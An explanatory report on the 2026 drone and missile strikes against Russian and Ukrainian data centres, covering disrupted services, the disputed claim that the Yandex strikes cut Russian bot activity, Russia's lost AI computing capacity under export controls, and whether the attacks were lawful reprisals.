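Companies with spare sites coped much better. Datagroup's services kept running from backups after Russia damaged its Kyiv centre, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Anatolii Frolenkov, who represents a Ukrainian internet exchange, told the Kyiv Independent that many providers can't afford this much duplication. He still thought cutting off the whole country would be extremely difficult.

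Russia also said it had struck a data centre of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. Hackers had attacked the same company in December 2023, wiping thousands of its virtual servers and cutting off about 24 million customers. Ukraine's security service blamed a Russian military intelligence unit. Kyivstar restored its services in just over a week, partly because its buildings and equipment were physically intact. Yandex has also suffered a cyberattack, a large flood of junk traffic in 2021, but said its services were unaffected. TechRadar's *Yandex says it's facing the biggest DDoS attack in history* does not link that attack to any state.

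### The October strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VK

Ukrainian drones first hit a Yandex data centre on 8 October, in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow. They caused a fire and forced the company to close the site, which housed tens of thousands of servers. Cyprus Mail's *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub* (2026), a Reuters report, says there had been no confirmed major attack on a Russian data centre before. Drones disabled part of Yandex's Kaluga site on 9 October and shut down its Vladimir site on 11 October. Yandex had five large data centres according to Reuters, or six according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026).

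Russians had trouble paying in shops, ordering taxis and opening stored photographs. The damage spread well beyond Yandex's own products because other companies rent its servers. Users complained about the online marketplace Wildberries and the supermarket chains Magnit and Pyaterochka, among others. Taxi drivers began taking orders by telephone and receiving addresses by text message. Yandex restored its main services only towards the end of October, according to Vedomosti.

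In November, Yandex said it had recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data. The remaining 2.84% cannot be recovered because the strikes wrecked the equipment and those customers kept no backups on the platform (Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026)). The company has since made backups the default for new virtual machines. It also opened a replacement cloud zone in 13 days, which it says normally takes months.

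On 14 October, drones hit a Sberbank data centre under construction in Balakovo, on the Volga. Sberbank is Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main domestic rival in AI. The bank said all its services were working normally, but users reported problems with several, including its chatbot GigaChat (Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia*). Both accounts may be true, since other Russian services were failing at the same time and Sberbank has two older data centres.

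Another drone struck a data centre of the social media company VK on the night of 17–18 October. VK said its services stayed available. The Ukrainian article *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (LB.ua, 2026) counts six damaged sites among the three companies' 12 large data centres, but Vedomosti lists five strikes.

President Putin responded on 2 November with a decree requiring commercial data centres to keep 10% of their capacity in reserve. The reserve is for approved services that the government wants to keep running during attacks and internet shutdowns.

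### The claim about Russian bots

President Zelensky said that the strikes on Yandex had reduced activity by pro-Russian bots, which are automated accounts that spread propaganda on social media. A widely shared chart from Cloudflare, an American internet company, seemed to confirm this. It showed that bot traffic from Yandex's network had dropped to 0.4% of its recent peak.

The chart measured what Cloudflare calls bot traffic, which includes any automated request to a website. Most of the missing requests came from the software that Yandex's search engine uses to index the web. Cybernews' *Yandex bot traffic fell, but the troll farm story does not hold* traces the confusion to the two meanings of "bot".

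Cloudflare then found that malicious bots had mostly moved to other Russian hosting companies. Russian bot requests aimed at gambling accounts rose over the week from 167.7 million to 170.1 million. On one social media platform, bot requests to post, reply or like fell by 5.7% (Tom's Hardware's *Malicious Russian disinformation bot traffic barely flinches after Ukraine strikes Yandex*). Cloudflare sees only traffic that passes through its own network, so it did not rule out some effect.

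Ukraine's own Center for Countering Disinformation also found only a brief dip. It recorded 2,231 posts from suspicious accounts on 9 October and 4,711 two days later, more than before the first strike, according to UA.News' *Russian botnets quickly resumed operations after attacks on Yandex data centers*. LB.ua was still repeating the original claim in mid-November, citing Ukrainian analysts who had seen less activity from some networks, but the evidence supports an interruption of a few days at most.

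### What Russia lost in AI computing

Yandex has three supercomputers for training AI, named Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin. Yandex announced in 2021 that the first two were in Sasovo and the third was in Vladimir. All three run on Nvidia's A100, a chip released in 2020.

CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА* (2026) reports that Yandex announced its three supercomputers were undamaged and that it was moving them to new sites, but gave no date for restarting them. After the first strike, Yandex could not say whether the equipment would work again, and for several weeks it looked as if Ukraine might have destroyed it. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the announcement, and Yandex has an interest in reassuring its investors because it has withdrawn its financial forecasts for the year. If the announcement is true, Yandex lost some months of computing time but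 kept the chips.

There is no sound public estimate of Russia's total AI computing, so these machines' share of it is unknown. They were the three fastest Russian supercomputers on the international TOP500 list in 2021, but that list includes only machines whose owners submit results. Yandex also has other AI hardware. One of its executives told Forbes that servers which answer users' requests by day train models at night.

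The number of chips can be estimated from the machines' performance. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* gives their theoretical peaks as 29.42, 20.03 and 20.64 petaflops, about 70 in total. Nvidia rates one A100 at 0.0195 petaflops for this type of calculation, so

70 / 0.0195 ≈ 3,600 chips.

An A100 has roughly a third the AI performance of the newer H100, so the three machines together are equivalent to about 1,100 H100s. Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is about 600 times that amount.

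Analysts expect the strikes to have little effect on the global AI race. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin argues that this is because Russia is nowhere near the frontier. He cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate that it is as much as three to five years behind the US and China. Sberbank puts the gap at six to nine months, but it is describing its own industry. Martin did expect the strikes to set back Russian AI because the A100s would be hard to replace, but he wrote this on 16 October, before Yandex said the chips had survived.

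The Balakovo strike may matter more in the long run. Cyprus Mail's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia’s biggest data centre* (2026) reports that Sberbank planned to put Russia's biggest supercomputer there in 2027. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026) says it is unclear whether the attack will delay the project. If the chips had not arrived before the attack, Sberbank can still install them elsewhere.

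### Destruction under an embargo

A bombed data centre loses its building, its power and cooling equipment, and perhaps its chips. Russian builders can replace the building. Mediasat reports that rebuilding Yandex's centres and fitting new equipment could take up to six months if there are no further attacks. Chips are harder to replace because the US restricted exports of the A100 to Russia in 2022. According to LB.ua, Russian buyers who go through third countries now wait longer and pay several times the normal price.

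Destroying AI chips does more lasting harm when an embargo limits how fast the victim can replace them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country can smuggle in at most 200 AI chips a month and is already doing so. A strike that destroys 2,000 of them puts it ten months behind its plans, and it can't catch up by spending more, because every replacement uses up a chip it would have had anyway. A country that can buy freely can place a larger order.

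The same logic affects how long a maiming attack would delay a developer under MAIM. Critics expect a sabotaged developer to rebuild and carry on. A well-funded American company could probably do so, but a Chinese developer that depends on smuggled chips might find it harder, although China makes some of its own. If the attack destroyed chips, export controls that the US adopted for other reasons could extend the delay from weeks to many months.

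Yandex's experience suggests that destroying a data centre's computers is harder than it sounds. The drones closed two sites completely, but the company says the supercomputers inside survived intact. An attack can easily disable the power supply while leaving the scarcest equipment fit to be moved elsewhere by lorry.

An embargoed owner can also build up reserves in advance. Yandex says it had already invested in reserve capacity and bought the equipment it needed, so it doesn't plan to increase its capital spending (CNews). It has not said how much of that equipment was for AI. A stockpile like this can replace what one round of strikes destroys, but the owner then has to restock from the same slow suppliers.

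Russia's own rules on storing data at home slow its recovery from strikes. Ukrainian providers have kept backups on servers in the European Union, while the Russian rules limit companies' ability to do the same, Mint reports. Some Russian companies have nonetheless begun to look for hosting in Kazakhstan.

### What each side says

Russia says the data centres it struck served the Ukrainian military. On 27 September, its defence ministry said that the centres of Kyivstar and Omega Telecom had provided high-speed internet to the armed forces, and joked that Ukrainian soldiers were now having a "digital detox" (Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026)). Two days later, it said that two more Kyiv centres had processed and transmitted data for the army (Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Two Data Centers in Kiev and Cargo Vessels*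 (2026)). The ministry gave no evidence in either statement. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, called the data centres critical civilian infrastructure and said that people depend on them for warnings of incoming missiles.

Ukraine justifies the strikes as retaliation. Zelensky did not explicitly claim the attack on Sasovo, but he said that day, "We always respond in mirror-like fashion" (Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*). *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes the attacks as part of a wider Ukrainian campaign to weaken the Russian economy by targeting its largest companies. LB.ua says that Russian data centres also coordinate military supplies and process intelligence, but doesn't connect this work to any particular site.

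Russia's explanation is closer to what the law requires, because Russia names a military use for each target. This is only a claim, and an army that bombs an office building in a capital city has a motive to make it. Even if the claim is true, the law also required Russia to weigh the expected deaths of people in the building against the military gain.

### Reprisals

If a Yandex data centre met the test for a military objective, Ukraine could attack it under the ordinary rules, even if its motive was retaliation. Russia's earlier strikes would be legally relevant only if the data centre was civilian, because Ukraine would then have to defend the attack as a reprisal. A reprisal is an act that would normally break the law of armed conflict, taken to make an enemy stop breaking that law. It is the wartime counterpart of a countermeasure, except that it can involve force.

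Additional Protocol I rules out this defence. Article 52 says that civilian objects "shall not be the object of attack or of reprisals", and Article 51 protects civilians in the same way. Russia and Ukraine are both parties, and unlike Britain in 1998, neither reserved a right to take such reprisals when it joined. If Russia unlawfully bombed a civilian data centre in Kyiv, that did not give Ukraine the right to bomb a civilian one in Vladimir. Russia can't use the October strikes to justify its next attack either.

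States agreed to the ban because reprisals harm people who had no part in the original violation. Each side also tends to believe that the other started it, so one reprisal leads to another.

The law is less settled for countries outside the Protocol, such as Iran and the US. In 2005, the ICRC's study of customary law found a trend towards banning reprisals against civilians during hostilities, but not yet a firm rule. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had held in 2000 that the rule already existed. Even states that still claim a right to such reprisals accept that they must be a proportionate last resort, normally after a warning, and must end once the enemy obeys the law. Zelensky did not offer to stop when he spoke of mirroring Russia.

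Ukraine's better argument would be that the sites were military objectives. The Sasovo data centre is on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool maker that supplies the defence industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* said at first that the factory might have been the target. If so, the damage to the data centre was incidental, and Ukraine would only have to show that it was not excessive. But drones hit two more Yandex sites within three days, which makes it hard to believe that the Sasovo data centre was hit by accident.

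Balakovo raises two further difficulties. First, Ukraine would have to show that the unfinished centre already served the Russian military or was going to. Ukrainian analysts quoted in EMPR's *Sberbank Data Center Attack Disrupts Services* say that its first phase was already operating, but do not say whom it served. Second, the site lies next to a nuclear power station. Article 56 of the Protocol prohibits attacking even a military objective near such a plant if the attack could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses. The regional governor said afterwards that all infrastructure was working normally. A drone aimed at the data centre may never have posed that danger, but Ukraine's planners had to be sure of this before launching it.
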